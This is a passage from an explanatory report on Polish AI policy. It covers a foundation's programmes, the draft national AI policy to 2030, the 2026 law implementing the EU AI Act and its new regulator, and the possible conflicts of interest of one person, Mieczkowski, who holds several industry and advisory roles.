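- The Members Hub runs the founders' joint projects, with plans to help smaller companies go digital and start-ups grow.
- The Future Thinking Hub produces reports. It planned studies of disinformation and of the EU's digital identity wallet, and a fifth edition of *Time for the Digital Economy*, a set of recommendations for national policy.
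- Digital Education for Society covers training in new skills, healthy habits online and the protection of children.

None of the three is specifically about AI, the subject of the foundation's best-known early reports. The foundation planned instead to keep supporting AI Poland and another national initiative, TechPL. Mieczkowski leads both the foundation's work and AI Poland, so he still leads work on AI, although it has moved to another organisation.

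### Poland's AI policy and AI law

AI Poland wants a say in legislation, and it began work just before the government produced a draft AI policy to 2030 and a law on AI systems. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji (2026) sent out the draft policy for comment on 15 April, allowing 30 days for replies. It is unclear whether the government has adopted the policy since. Most of the law has been in force since 11 August 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026).

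The draft policy deals with some of the faults that respondents to the foundation's 2021 survey found in the previous policy. It makes the minister for digital affairs the coordinator, has a section on funding and sets numerical targets for 2030. The government wants to raise the computing power for AI in PLGrid, the national research computing network, from 3 to 40 exaflops. At least 80% of bodies that carry out public tasks should be using AI tools, and at least 1,000 public bodies should have tested PLLuM, another Polish language model.

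The draft also calls for supporting PLLuM and Bielik so that they can compete globally, which would benefit SpeakLeash, one of AI Poland's founding members. Mieczkowski asked for something similar at the launch, but many others were making the same argument, and the overlap does not show that he influenced the text.

The law puts the EU's AI Act into practice in Poland. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 11 June 2026. President Karol Nawrocki announced on 24 July that he had signed it, along with a ban on keeping dogs and cats chained up (Rzeczpospolita, *Nowy zakaz dla właścicieli psów i kotów. Prezydent podpisał tzw. ustawę łańcuchową*, 2026).

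Its main creation is the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence, a regulator that enforces the AI Act. Ministers must ask for the Commission's opinion on draft laws and policies about AI. The Commission also has to support innovation, partly by running "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test AI systems under supervision.

For smaller companies, the most useful part of the Sejm's *Ustawa z dnia 11 czerwca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) may be the individual opinion. A company that is unsure how the rules apply to its product can request one by paying 150 zloty, describing the facts and giving its own reading of the law. The regulator has 30 days to answer, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's reading counts as the official opinion. The regulator can correct an opinion later, but a company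 must not suffer for having followed it in the meantime.

The Sejm's text gives the regulator a chair, two deputies and four members. Four bodies each choose one member: the competition authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator UKE, for which Mieczkowski once worked as a consultant. The chair may invite outside specialists, but only to advise. On 18 September the Sejm appointed Pamela Krzypkowska as the first chair, and the appointment then needed the Senate's consent, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Sejm powołał szefową Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026).

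While the law was still a draft, the separate Digital Poland Association asked for seats for universities and business organisations. Its head, Michał Kanownik, warned that ignoring the industry's concerns could hinder AI development in Poland, Poland Insight reported. The Sejm's text gave all four outside seats to public authorities. Neither Mieczkowski nor the foundation was named as taking part in the association's comments. It is unclear whether Mieczkowski, AI Poland or KIGEiT took a public position on either the law or the draft policy.

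### Several roles at once

Having one person hold these posts has practical advantages. If a Polish start-up has trouble with an EU rule, Mieczkowski can hear about it at AI Poland, raise it on KIGEiT's board and take it to Brussels through the European AI Forum. The foundation can supply research and events. As observers, COI and NASK can learn what companies want before a ministry drafts a law, and companies can learn what the state needs. Poland's AI industry is small enough that separate organisations would often invite the same people anyway.

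The same arrangement can make support for an idea look broader than it is. If the foundation, AI Poland, KIGEiT and the European AI Forum all back a proposal, an official may count four organisations, although Mieczkowski helps to lead each of them and their memberships partly overlap. For example, T-Mobile Polska and Ringier Axel Springer Polska belong to both the foundation and AI Poland.

The more serious potential conflict is with the government role. An expert who helps write digital policy should work for the public, while the president of an industry group works for its members. If Mieczkowski was still advising the committee after June 2025, he held both roles. His own firm could add a private interest if any of its clients stood to gain from the policies. Nothing on record shows that he misused any of these positions, and governments often need advice from people who work in the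 industry.

Whether there was a conflict of interest depends on when he held the government role, which documents he advised on, who the firm's clients were, and whether he declared his other posts and stood aside where they mattered. None of this appears in his profiles or in the announcements about AI Poland.
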